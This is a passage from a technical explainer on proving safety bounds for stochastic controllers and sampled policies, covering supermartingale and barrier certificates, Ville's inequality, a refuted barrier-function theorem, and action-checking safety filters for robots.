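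If "towards" is forbidden at x = 1, the agent can never leave positions 1 to 10, and the probability of staying safe forever rises from zero to one. That probability would return to zero if the ban were even slightly unreliable. For example, if a software fault let the forbidden step through once in every thousand times the agent drew it, the agent would again be certain to fall eventually, though only after about 157 million steps on average. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that a bound on a model's error over one step does not in general carry over to an infinite horizon.

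Wu and colleagues first compute a safe set that the system can never leave, whatever the disturbances. They then use their theorem to certify starts outside that set, using sampled disturbances to bound the probability of reaching it safely within K steps. In one of their examples, the safe region is a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies the distance r from the centre by 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d, where d lies between −1 and 1. At d = 1 the factor is 0.9 + r², so a worst-case guarantee is possible only where r² is at most 0.1, a tenth of the disc's area. But d is usually small, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the method certified 87 per cent of the disc, with lower probabilities for starts nearer the rim. For a start at r = 0.45, it guaranteed a probability of at least 0.94 of staying safe forever.

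### A false theorem about barrier functions

In continuous time, a well-known theorem seemed to offer almost-sure safety on easier terms. It concerned control barrier functions, which engineers use to restrict a controller's actions near the boundary of a safe region. Such a function h is positive inside the region and zero on its boundary. Without noise, it is enough to choose actions such that

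dh/dt ≥ −h

The value of h can then shrink no faster than e⁻ᵗ, so it never reaches zero.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, extended the idea to systems with noise. The state follows the equation

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW

where u is the control and W is Brownian motion, a path that wanders continuously at random. Clark replaced the rate of change of h with its drift, which is the average rate of change:

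(∂h/∂x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + ½ tr(σᵀ (∂²h/∂x²) σ) ≥ −h(x)

A function h is called a zero control barrier function if there is always a control that satisfies this condition. According to the theorem, a system stays safe forever with probability one if its control satisfies the condition at all times.

A stochastic zero-control barrier function does not guarantee safety with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample, a particle in Brownian motion with no control. The safe region is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The drift of h is zero, which is greater than −x whenever x is positive, so the barrier condition holds. But the particle's position at time t is normally distributed with variance t, so it can be negative. If the particle starts at x = 1, it has crossed zero with probability 0.32 by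 time 1 and 0.92 by time 100, and it eventually crosses with probability one.

The condition fails because it limits only the average movement. Over a short time Δt, drift moves the particle by an amount proportional to Δt, but noise typically moves it by √Δt, which is much larger. Over a ten-thousandth of a second, for example, the noise moves it by about a hundredth of a unit.

The mistake in the proof was in an induction. Clark chose a small level θ and divided time into intervals, separated by the moments when h crossed θ. In each interval, he compared h with a second process that was easier to bound, and showed that if h was at or above this process at the start, it was still at or above it at the end. Repeating this step for each interval covers all of time only if the crossing times go to infinity. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in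 any period afterwards, however short. All the crossing times after the start are almost surely the same moment, as So and colleagues prove, so the induction never gets past that moment, even after infinitely many intervals.

They list five later papers that relied on the guarantee. Clark co-wrote the letter, so the error is not in dispute. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) had already noticed that the theorem contradicted another published result, under which the state can leave the safe region in finite time. They gave an example of a controlled system that meets the condition and can still leave the region, and concluded that the condition provides safety only "in probability".

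Clark's paper had used the same induction for reciprocal barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the boundary. So and colleagues could neither complete that proof nor find a counterexample, but they proved the result in another way. Taking 1/h as the reciprocal function then gave them a repaired condition for h:

μ − σₕ²/h ≥ −h² · α(h)

Here μ is the drift of h, σₕ is the strength of the noise in h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The new term is σₕ²/h. If σₕ = 1, the drift away from the boundary must be about 10 at h = 0.1 and about 1,000 at h = 0.001. No motor can provide unlimited force, so in practice the condition cannot be met unless the noise fades near the boundary. Nishimura and Hoshino's almost-sure condition contains an equivalent term, and they also find that the control generally becomes infinite at the boundary.

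Even a push that grows without limit near the boundary may not prevent a crossing if it grows too slowly. So and colleagues consider drifts for which μ/σₕ² = γ/hᵖ, with γ positive. If p is less than 1 and the noise does not vanish, h reaches zero with positive probability. It never reaches zero if p is greater than 1, or if p = 1 and γ is at least 1/2. A drift of 1/√h, for example, does not prevent a crossing, even though it is infinite at the boundary. The borderline case p = 1, γ = 1/2 describes the distance between a fixed point and a particle in Brownian motion on a plane. The particle comes arbitrarily close to the point but never hits it.

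A controller that runs on a computer cannot meet even the repaired condition exactly, because it holds each command for a short time between updates, and Brownian noise can carry the state over the boundary in that time. Later papers have tended to offer weaker guarantees. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) cites the correction, and Mestres and colleagues say they give a finite-horizon guarantee because systems under random disturbances are difficult to control.

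### Checking each action before it runs

If the noise is bounded, or the developer is willing to assume it is, a simpler approach is to leave the policy unchanged and check every action it samples. A program called a safety filter predicts where each action would lead and blocks the action if the predicted outcome is not safe enough.

The two main ways a filter can handle a rejected action are masking and projection. Masking removes the unacceptable actions and draws from the rest, as in the edge example. For a continuous action, the filter can do this by redrawing until an action passes. Projection replaces a rejected action with the nearest acceptable one. If 30 per cent of a car's random steering commands are too far to the left, projection sets them all to the leftmost angle allowed, whereas masking spreads them over the acceptable angles in proportion to the policy's probabilities.

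*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) measures the difference with relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If a fraction β of the policy's draws pass the check, masking has a relative entropy of log(1/β), the smallest possible for any method that executes only acceptable actions. At x = 1 in the edge example, β is 3/4 and the relative entropy is 0.29. For projection, it is infinite if the policy has a probability density, because projection gives positive probability to commands at the boundary, which had probability zero under the original policy.

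A filter that pushes a robot off its usual path may keep it safe but leave it unable to finish its task. This matters for diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and can behave erratically in situations the demonstrations do not contain.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the filter change only the robot's speed along the path. Its method, PACS, uses reachability analysis, which computes every position that the robot and a nearby person could occupy over a given period. The filter checks the next part of the planned movement together with the braking manoeuvre that would follow. If both pass, the robot carries on. Otherwise, it performs the last braking manoeuvre that passed. Safety follows by induction, because the robot starts in a safe state and always has a verified way to stop.

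The proof assumes known limits on errors in measuring people's positions, on how fast people move and accelerate, and on how far the robot strays from its planned trajectory. It also depends on which of two definitions of harm is used. The stricter definition requires the robot to be at a standstill whenever contact is possible, though a person may still walk into it. The other allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below the thresholds for pain and injury. Standing still is always acceptable, so this filter always has an acceptable action to fall back on, but a drone in flight would need a different fallback.

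The researchers tested PACS on three simulated tasks with a robot arm and a moving object, with 100 runs of each task. Without a filter, the robot completed the tasks in 91 per cent of runs but was not safe. With PACS, it completed them in 69 per cent of runs under the stricter definition and 72 per cent under the other. With a filter that used a control barrier function to steer the robot away from the object, it completed them in 4 per cent.

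A diffusion policy can propose several different actions in the same situation, and Moroncelli and Roveda's method, CAST, uses this. It draws a few short sequences of commands, typically eight, and checks each against a constraint such as a minimum distance from a moving obstacle. To pass, a sequence must keep a safety margin at every predicted step, including some further steps in which the robot brakes or holds still. From the sequences that pass, CAST executes the one that a group of small neural networks, called the critic, rates as most likely to complete the task. If none pass, a fallback such as a conventional filter or a backup manoeuvre takes over.

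Their first theorem assumes that the robot starts in a safe state and is always within a distance δ of its predicted position, and that the obstacle is always within a stated distance of its forecast position. Under these assumptions, every step of every approved sequence is safe, no matter how many sequences the policy draws or how bad the critic's ratings are.

The second part of the theorem allows the forecasts of the obstacle to be wrong sometimes. The developer records at least 1/ε episodes of the obstacle's movement, finds the largest forecast error in each, relative to the expected size of such errors, and sets the margin so that a new episode exceeds it with probability at most ε. This gives

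P(the constraint fails at some time) ≤ ε + P(B)

where B is the event that the robot's own prediction error uses up the margin that remains. The recorded episodes must be statistically interchangeable with the new one, and the obstacle must not react to the robot, which excludes most people. The probability ε is an average over the recorded data as well as the new episode, so it can be higher for an unlucky set of recordings. Nothing in the procedure measures P(B). When the robot executes a fallback that did not pass the check, there may be no margin left at all, and the bound can become useless.

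The CAST filter greatly reduced violations in simulation but did not eliminate them. A robot arm had to move a can under five constraints, with 200 episodes for each. The highest violation rate under any one constraint was 73.5 per cent with no filter, 2.5 per cent with a conventional filter and 0.5 per cent, or one episode in 200, with CAST. By the theorem, a violation can occur with CAST only if a prediction error exceeds its margin or the robot executes an action that did not pass the check. With a moving obstacle, the robot completed the task without a violation in 34 per cent of episodes with no filter, 61 per cent with the conventional filter and 89 per cent with CAST.

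An action can pass the check and still lead to a state where the policy almost never proposes another acceptable one. At x = 1 in the edge example, the probability that none of eight draws is acceptable is (1/4)⁸, or one in 65,536. Suppose each draw has probability at least b of being acceptable and leading to another state where the same is true. Then, with N draws per decision, the risk of running out of acceptable actions within ℓ decisions is at most ℓ(1 − b)ᴺ. For 100 decisions and b = 1/2, this bound is 0.39 with eight draws and 0.0015 with sixteen.

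More draws do not always help, however. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that as N grows, the best possible probability of finding an acceptable action at each of the next ℓ decisions tends to either zero or one. It tends to one only if the policy has a positive probability of drawing an acceptable action that leaves it in an equally good position for the remaining decisions. Only the fallback can find a way out that lies outside the policy's support. An extended version of CAST simulates what the policy would do after each candidate and avoids candidates that lead to dead ends. When a forbidden zone blocked one of a wheeled robot's usual routes, the extended version raised the robot's success rate from 81 to 99 per cent.

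The safety guarantees of both methods come from the filter and its predictions, not from the policy. They would hold even if someone replaced the diffusion model with a program designed to hit people, as long as the filter's assumptions still held. A developer can therefore retrain the policy without proving the guarantees again, but may need to recheck the assumptions, because a policy that moves faster or lifts heavier objects can cause larger prediction errors.

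### An "almost sure" claim for guided diffusion

Cheng, Tang and Yang (2025), in *Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models*, try to build safety into the sampler instead. Their method, S²Diff, learns a function V of the state that should be zero at the target, at most c in safe states and above c in unsafe ones. The sampler favours trajectories along which V falls. Since it is impossible to learn a perfect V from finite data, they allow a "bad" region of volume less than ε in which V may fail to fall. Their main theorem states that, from any safe start x₀ and under the sampled policy,

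V(xₜ) ≤ exp(−λ₁t) · V(x₀) + M · ε^(1/n) for all t ≥ 0, almost surely

where n is the number of dimensions of the state, and λ₁ and M are positive constants.

The theorem's assumptions do not rule out unsafe actions altogether. They require that outside the bad region some control makes V fall fast enough, but not that the sampler chooses it. The sampler only penalizes controls that fail to do this, so they keep a positive probability, much as the worst action does under a softmax policy. The sampler's target distribution excludes planned trajectories that enter unsafe states, but the sampler approximates that distribution by repeatedly averaging over a limited number of candidates, and an average of safe trajectories can be unsafe.

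The proof has further gaps. It models the randomness as Brownian noise, but then applies an inequality that requires every random change in V to be bounded, which is not true of Brownian noise. The inequality limits the total change over N steps to roughly √(N log N), apart from finitely many values of N. This limit does not imply Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that V falls at every step from some point on. A running total that goes up or down by one on each toss of a fair coin also stays within such a limit in the long run, yet it continues to rise on about half of the tosses. Even if V did fall at every step from some point on, the system could have become unsafe before then.

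Even if the theorem's inequality were true, it would not guarantee safety from every safe start. If V(x₀) is just below c, V could later rise above c because of the extra term M · ε^(1/n). In high dimensions, this term shrinks very slowly as ε falls. In a simulation of an F-16 fighter with a 16-dimensional state, the researchers estimated by random sampling that the bad region took up 2.4 per cent of the state space. If the whole space has volume 1, ε^(1/n) is 0.024^(1/16), or about 0.79.

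The experiments are also inconsistent with S²Diff being safe with probability one from every starting state. On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor drone that had to avoid obstacles, S²Diff stayed safe from 19 of 20 starting states. The three other methods compared stayed safe from between 9 and 15.

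## Building a martingale certificate

When no choice of actions can bring the risk to zero, a developer can still prove an upper limit on it. The usual method gives each state a number meant to be at least as large as the risk from that state. A one-step calculation in each state then shows whether the expected number at the next state is no larger than the current one.

### Three conditions

The developer looks for a function V of the state with these properties:

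- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- In every other state, the expected value of V one step later is no higher than V(s):

Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ≤ V(s)

The inner sum averages over the environment's responses to an action, and the outer sum averages over the actions the policy may sample. For continuous actions or states, integrals replace the sums. If V has all three properties, the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set from a state s is at most V(s). The stochastic barrier function of Chatterjee and colleagues, described earlier, has the same form on a different scale. Dividing it by 100 turns its thresholds of 1 and 100 into 0.01 and 1.

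The outer sum makes the certificate apply to a sampled policy. If the agent near the edge always took its most probable action, a function V equal to 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere would meet all three conditions and prove that the agent never falls. When the agent samples its actions, the expected next value of V from x = 1 is 1/4, which is greater than V(1) = 0, so the third condition fails.

The constant function V = 1 meets the conditions for every system, but it proves only that the risk is at most 1. The difficulty is finding a V that is small at the start states.

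### Ville's inequality

The third condition makes the value of V along a trajectory a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its present value. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares a supermartingale to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game, where, on average, each round leaves the fortune the same or lower.

Ville's inequality states that a gambler in such a game who can never go into debt is unlikely to become rich. If Mₜ is the fortune after t rounds, then for any λ > 0,

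P(Mₜ ≥ λ for some t) ≤ E[M₀] / λ

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops playing as soon as the fortune reaches λ. Stopping early cannot make an unfair game profitable, so the expected fortune after t rounds is still at most E[M₀]. If the gambler has reached λ by then, the fortune is at least λ. Otherwise it is at least zero. The expected fortune is therefore at least λ times the probability of having reached λ, which gives

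λ · P(the fortune reaches λ by round t) ≤ E[M₀]

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so the same limit holds however long the game lasts.

For the certificate, λ is 1 and M₀ is V(x), where x is the start state. V is at least 1 in the unsafe set, so the probability of entering it is at most V(x). The gambler in the proof stops at λ, so the third condition has to hold only where V is below 1, and what the system does after a failure doesn't affect the bound.

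The proof fails if the certificate V can take negative values. Suppose the agent moved each way with probability 1/2. The function V(x) = 1 − x equals 1 at the edge, and its expected next value always equals its present value. At x = 10 it would give an upper bound of −9 on the probability of falling, although this agent eventually falls with probability 1.

### The agent near the edge

For the original agent, a natural guess is V(x) = rˣ with r between 0 and 1, which is positive everywhere and equals 1 at the edge. The third condition becomes

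(3/4) · rˣ⁺¹ + (1/4) · rˣ⁻¹ ≤ rˣ

Multiplying by 4 and dividing by rˣ⁻¹ gives 3r² − 4r + 1 ≤ 0, or (3r − 1)(r − 1) ≤ 0. Any r from 1/3 to 1 satisfies this. The smallest gives the best bound, and with r = 1/3 the two sides are equal:

(3/4) · 3⁻⁽ˣ⁺¹⁾ + (1/4) · 3⁻⁽ˣ⁻¹⁾ = (1/4 + 3/4) · 3⁻ˣ = 3⁻ˣ

So V(x) = 3⁻ˣ is a martingale, and the risk from x = 10 is at most 3⁻¹⁰ = 1/59,049. This bound is the exact risk because the agent either reaches the edge, where V is exactly 1, or moves away forever, so that V tends to zero. The choice r = 1/2 is also valid, but its bound of 1/1,024 is about 58 times too high.

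On the slippery floor, the agent moves away with probability 0.70. The expected next value of 3⁻ˣ is then 0.70/3 + 0.30 × 3 = 1.13 times its present value, so 3⁻ˣ is no longer a valid certificate. The function (3/7)ˣ replaces it and gives a risk of about one in 4,800.

V also bounds the agent's remaining risk of falling as the episode goes on. What happens next depends only on the present state, so the proof can start again from any state the agent reaches. At x = 15, the remaining risk is about one in 14 million, and at x = 1 it is one in three. Since V(1) = 1/3, Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever reaching x = 1 to 3⁻¹⁰ ÷ (1/3), or one in 19,683. An operator can use the same inequality to set an alarm.

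### A limited number of steps

With the wall that keeps it from going beyond x = 10, the agent eventually falls with probability one, so no function can prove a useful bound for unlimited time. The function 3⁻ˣ fails at the wall, where its expected next value is

(3/4) · 3⁻¹⁰ + (1/4) · 3⁻⁹ = 1.5 · 3⁻¹⁰

V can therefore rise by up to c = 0.5 × 3⁻¹⁰ per step, on average. For an episode of T steps, the developer can add all these possible rises at the start and remove one at each step:

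Mₜ = V(xₜ) + c · (T − t)

The second term falls by c at every step, which makes up for any expected rise in the first. M is never negative during the episode, and it is at least 1 if the agent falls. By Ville's inequality,

P(the agent falls within T steps) ≤ V(x) + c · T

For 1,000 steps from x = 10, the bound is 501/59,049, or 0.0085. The true risk is 0.0055. Most of the gap comes from adding c at every step, even though the agent spends about a third of its time away from the wall, where V does not rise. The bound reaches 1 at 118,096 steps, when the true risk is about 0.49.

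A different function gives a better bound. Let τ(x) be the average number of steps before an agent starting at x falls, which is 177,124 at the wall. Each step reduces τ by one on average, so the function V(x) = 1 − τ(x)/177,124 rises by an average of 1/177,124 per step everywhere, from 0 at the wall to 1 at the edge. For 1,000 steps from the wall, it gives a bound of 1,000/177,124, or 0.0056, which is almost the true value. But calculating τ is about as hard as calculating the risk.

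We can also update the finite-horizon bound during the episode. If the agent is at x = 8 after 600 of the 1,000 steps, the first certificate bounds its remaining risk by V(8) + 400c = 209/59,049, or about 0.0035.

Cosner and colleagues criticise bounds that grow by a fixed amount per step as weak for controllers based on barrier functions. They use a barrier function h that never exceeds a maximum M. If the expected next value of h is always at least αh, with α between 0 and 1, their theorem gives

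P(the system leaves the safe region within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h(x₀)/M) · αᴷ

With α = 0.999, a system that starts at h = M leaves within 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.63. Treating the same condition as a rise of up to 0.001 per step would give only the trivial bound of 1. Other finite-time methods also require their functions to be bounded. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for some kinds of finite-time bound.

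### From stability to barrier certificates

These certificates grew out of research on stability, the tendency of a disturbed system to stay close to where it should be. In the nineteenth century, Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove stability without solving a system's equations, by finding a function that always decreases, as energy does in a pendulum with friction. Random disturbances can push such a function up, so in the 1960s Kushner, in *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, required it to decrease only on average.

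His system moves in continuous time under Brownian noise, and his condition is that V is non-negative and its drift is at most zero wherever V is below a level λ. Then

P(V reaches λ) ≤ V(x) / λ

The 1974 paper gives the same result for systems that move in steps. Here the unsafe set is the region where V is at least λ. Kushner also proves that if V falls by at least ε per step on average outside some region, the system always returns to that region, taking at most V(x)/ε steps on average.

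Kushner noticed that raising V to a power can improve the bound. If Vⁿ also never rises on average, the bound falls from V(x)/λ to (V(x)/λ)ⁿ. In one of his examples, a controller measures an error at random intervals, and the error is multiplied by a random factor each time. Suppose the factor is 1.2 or 0.5 with equal probability. With V equal to the size of the error, the probability that the error ever grows tenfold is at most 1/10. The cube of the error also shrinks on average, by about 7 per cent per step, which lowers the bound to 1/1,000. The fourth power grows on average, so it gives no bound. In the earlier paper, Kushner used this to design controls, looking for the smallest control that keeps a high enough power of V from rising on average.

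Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas adapted the method to unsafe sets of any shape in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). A designer specifies the start states and the unsafe states. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) summarises the conditions on V: it must be non-negative, at least 1 in unsafe states, below 1 in start states, and non-increasing in expectation. The risk from any start state is then at most γ, the highest value of V among the start states.

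When polynomials describe the system, a computer can find both V and the bound by convex optimization, for which efficient methods exist. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2007) point out in the journal version, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, that the method does not require calculating which states the system can reach.

A condition on drift can bound the probability of reaching an unsafe region. The Brownian particle that refuted the theorem about zero control barrier functions is an example. It starts at x = 1, the region x < 0 is unsafe, and the episode ends if the particle reaches x = 10. The function V(x) = 1 − x/10 has zero drift, is never negative before the episode ends, and equals 1 at the boundary x = 0. The particle therefore reaches x = 0 before x = 10 with probability at most V(1) = 0.9, which is also the exact probability. Raising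 the upper limit brings the bound closer to 1, which is consistent with the fact that a particle with no upper limit eventually crosses the boundary.

### Reaching a target as well

A robot that never moves may be perfectly safe and quite useless. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced certificates which also prove that the system reaches a target. For a required probability p, a reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V that meets four conditions:

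- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every start state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- For some ε > 0, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε in every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

The system then reaches the target, without entering the unsafe set first, with probability at least p. The proof follows V along the trajectory until either the system reaches the target, after which the value is set to 0, or V reaches 1/(1 − p), after which the value stays at that level. A non-negative supermartingale always converges, and because V has to keep falling by ε on average until one of these events, the value can only converge to 0 or 1/(1 − p). By Ville's inequality, it ends at the upper level with probability at most 1 − p. With no target and ε = 0, the conditions are those for a stochastic barrier function.

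In the edge example, suppose the agent should reach x = 20 without falling. The function 3⁻ˣ does not fall by a fixed amount on average, so it does not meet the fourth condition. Since the agent moves half a step away from the edge per time step on average, adding a small multiple of the remaining distance solves the problem:

W(x) = 3⁻ˣ + 0.000001 · (20 − x)

W falls by 0.0000005 per step on average. Divided by W(10), W is 1 at the start and about 37,000 at the edge, so the agent reaches x = 20 safely with probability at least 1 − 1/37,000. A smaller multiple would bring the permitted risk closer to 1/59,049.

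Žikelić and colleagues trained neural networks to serve as the policy and as V. The highest probabilities they could certify were 93.3 per cent for a two-dimensional system, 92.1 per cent for balancing a pendulum and 90.4 per cent for avoiding two obstacles. The resulting upper bounds on the probability of failure, about 7 to 10 per cent, are far too high for most safety-critical uses, though the actual failure rates may be much lower. The policies are deterministic, and all the randomness comes from disturbances.

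The researchers also started from poorly trained policies. They found no certificate for any of the three tasks when they kept these policies fixed and trained only V. Training the policy as well let them certify 96.7 per cent for the two-dimensional system and 80.9 per cent for the obstacles, but they still failed with the pendulum.

### When V is not a supermartingale

A certificate is a function on states, while Ville's inequality applies to the process formed by that function's values along a random trajectory. Neustroev (2026), in *The Treachery of Certificates*, warns that even practitioners often confuse the two, and that this can invalidate a proof. One function can produce many supermartingales, depending on how one stops, shifts or adjusts it over time.

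The raw values of V along the trajectory may not form a supermartingale. With the wall at x = 10, for example, 3⁻ˣ is not a supermartingale until c(T − t) is added. *Lyapunov stochastic function*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, also mentions functions that must be modified to yield a supermartingale. In the continuous-time certificates of Neustroev and colleagues, the supermartingale is a stopped process, which stays constant after a certain event.

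Forgetting about the stopping can turn a correct calculation into a false claim. Suppose the agent with the wall starts at x = 5, and an inspector checks V(x) = 3⁻ˣ only at positions 1 to 9. The inequality holds at each of these positions, and V(5) = 1/243. But the agent will probably reach the wall, where V rises on average, and it eventually falls with probability one. V is a supermartingale only if the process is stopped when the agent first reaches the edge or the wall, so 1/243 bounds only the risk of falling before the first visit to the wall.

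A state that leaves out part of the past causes a similar error. Suppose a policy draws "away" or "towards" once, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and repeats that action for the rest of the episode. Before the draw, each later action has probability 3/4 of being "away", as for the original agent. An inspector who describes the state by x alone might therefore accept 3⁻ˣ as a certificate, but this agent falls in one episode out of four. A supermartingale must not rise on average given everything that has happened so far, including the draw.

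### Does a certificate always exist?

Under the three conditions at the start of this section, every true bound on the risk has a certificate that proves it. Let r(s) be the true risk from state s. It is never negative, it equals 1 in the unsafe set, and in any other state it is the average of the risks in the possible next states. So r is itself a certificate, and it gives the exact bound. The method is therefore complete, meaning that it can prove every true claim of the kind it covers. A certificate can still be hard to find, because anyone who knew r would already know the risk.

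Other requirements, such as that a robot keeps returning to its charger forever, are harder to certify. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, consider requirements that do not depend on any finite number of initial steps. They divide the proof into two parts. The first treats everything outside some region as unsafe and uses the three conditions to bound the probability that the system ever leaves the region. The second shows that a system that stays in the region meets the requirement with probability one.

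They illustrate this with a gambler who starts with 10 units and wins or loses one unit per round, with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. The task is to prove a lower limit on the probability that the gambler eventually goes broke. The exact probability is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.6703. They choose an upper limit y and bound the probability that the fortune ever reaches it. Because a gambler who never reaches y goes broke with probability one, this also gives a lower limit on the probability of going broke. They can prove a probability of at least 0.62 with y = 50, at least 0.66 with y = 100, and at least 0.6702 with y = 200.

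Their theorems guarantee that some region gives a bound as close to the true probability as desired, and that for a system with finitely many states some region gives the exact probability. But the second part of the proof needs its own certificate, so the method is complete only if the rule for that part is complete.

Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) close this gap for systems with finitely or countably many states. In one of their examples, a casino lends without limit to a gambler who plays a fair game while solvent and an unfavourable one while in debt. With probability one, the gambler ends up in debt forever. A certificate that falls by at least ε per step while the gambler is solvent cannot prove this, because it would imply that the average time spent solvent is finite. In a fair game, even a gambler with one dollar takes infinitely long, on average, to fall into debt. Their method instead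 uses rules that need no fixed rate of decrease.

### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning programs already estimate a value function, which has some of the properties a certificate needs. It gives the expected total reward from each state under a policy, discounted by a factor γ per step. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of reward makes the value function a certificate.

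For the robot that has to keep returning to its charger, the reward is 1 at every step at the charger and 0 elsewhere. The value is at most 1/(1 − γ), and it rises on average on the way to the charger because the reward gets closer. So 1/(1 − γ) minus the value is a non-negative function that falls on average along the way. If the robot takes at most H steps on average to reach the charger from anywhere, the function falls by an average of at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step. With γ = 0.99 and H = 50, that is about 0.006.

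Under the theorem, this method produces a certificate if the policy meets the requirement with probability one. The theorem assumes that the policy does, so the guarantee for a particular policy comes from checking the certificate's conditions afterwards. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a grid small enough to calculate the value function exactly. A value function that a neural network has learned from experience is only approximate and may fail the check.

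Their result does not cover limits on a small but positive risk, where discounting understates the risk. Suppose a developer assigns a penalty of 1 for falling over the edge and uses the expected discounted penalty as V. Before a fall, the expected next value of V is V/γ, which is higher than V, so the third condition fails. With γ = 0.99, this V gives a risk of about one in 72,000 from x = 10, but the true risk is one in 59,049.

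### Certificates for families of models

A developer who does not know a probability exactly can look for a certificate that holds over a range of values. If the agent near the edge moves away with an unknown probability p of at least 0.70, the function (3/7)ˣ meets the conditions for every such p. This gives a bound of about one in 4,800 in all cases, even if p is 0.80 and the true risk is less than one in a million.

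Mallik and Žikelić get a separate bound for each value by treating the unknown quantities as part of the state. These extra coordinates never change during an episode, so the usual theorems still apply. In the edge example, the certificate becomes

V(x, p) = ((1 − p)/p)ˣ

This gives one in 4,800 for p = 0.70, one in 59,049 for p = 0.75 and one in 1,048,576 for p = 0.80. Their software searches for polynomial certificates. It can also divide the range of parameter values into a part where the requirement holds, a part where it fails and a remainder it cannot classify. They tested it on random walks with continuous states.

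The method's definitions exclude policies that randomize, but a developer can include a fixed sampled policy by treating its draws as part of the environment. The resulting system has no choice of action, which the definitions allow. When a developer also uses the method to design a policy, that policy may depend on the unknown values. A guarantee for such a policy is useful only if somebody measures those values before the controller runs.

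### What the method needs and where it loses accuracy

To check the third condition, a developer must calculate or bound the expected value of V in every relevant state. This requires a model that gives the probability of every next state, including the policy's exact action probabilities, and errors in the model can make the result wrong.

Even with a perfect model, the bound can be well above the true risk. For an infinite horizon, if V eventually reaches zero on every trajectory that stays safe, the difference has two sources. The first is any expected decrease in V. With V(x) = 2⁻ˣ, V falls by an average of an eighth of its current value at each step for the agent near the edge, and the bound is 58 times too high. The second is overshoot. If V is typically 5 when the system enters the unsafe set, the bound is about five times too high, because the proof uses only the fact that V is at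 least 1 there. If V stays positive on safe trajectories, its remaining value adds to the difference. Kushner advised tailoring the function to the system as closely as possible.

Finding such a function by hand is slow. According to *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, existing automatic methods often give useful bounds only for simple systems with few dimensions. The paper develops functions that are constant in each cell of a grid, and the bounds they give approach the best possible one as the cells become smaller. But with 100 intervals in each dimension, the grid for a six-dimensional system has a trillion cells. A neural network can represent V in higher dimensions without a grid, but training it to meet the conditions at sampled states does not prove that it meets them everywhere.

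## Checking the certificate when the policy is a neural network

When a neural network serves as V, a second program has to prove that the conditions hold between the states used in training.

### The learner-verifier loop

The reach-avoid certificates of Žikelić and colleagues come from a loop between two programs. The learner trains one network as the policy and another as V, and the verifier looks for states where V breaks its conditions. Each round has these steps:

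1. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce a loss. The loss is positive if V is too high at a start state, too low at an unsafe state, or does not fall enough on average from one step to the next.
2. The verifier covers the state space with a grid, so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point.
3. At each grid point, it computes an upper bound on the expected next value of V.
4. It checks that this bound is below the present value of V by a margin large enough to cover the states between the grid points.
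5. It checks the limits on V in every grid cell that contains start states or unsafe states.
6. If any check fails, it adds the offending states to the training data and makes the grid finer, and the next round begins.

In the third step, the verifier needs the average output of the neural network V over all possible disturbances, and no formula for this average is known. The learner estimates it from random samples, but such an estimate can be too low by chance, so it can't prove an upper bound. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that the verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells and finds a value that V cannot exceed in each cell. It does this with interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. The sum of these values, weighted by the cells' probabilities, is an upper bound on the average.

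The fourth step uses Lipschitz constants. A function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. If L_V, L_f and L_π are the constants of V, the environment and the policy, the verifier checks at each grid point x̃ that

E[V(next state)] < V(x̃) − τ · K, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

If a state x is within τ of the grid point x̃, V can be lower at x than at x̃ by up to L_V · τ. The policy's actions at the two states can differ by up to L_π · τ, so the next states can differ by up to L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ, and V at those next states by up to L_V times as much. These two errors in V add up to at most τ · K. For example, if L_V = 10, L_f = 2 and L_π = 1, then K is 50. On a grid with τ = 0.01, V must then fall by more than 0.5 on average in one step from every grid point.

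If the loop runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence that the policy is unsafe. The grid may be too coarse, or the learner may not have found a suitable V.

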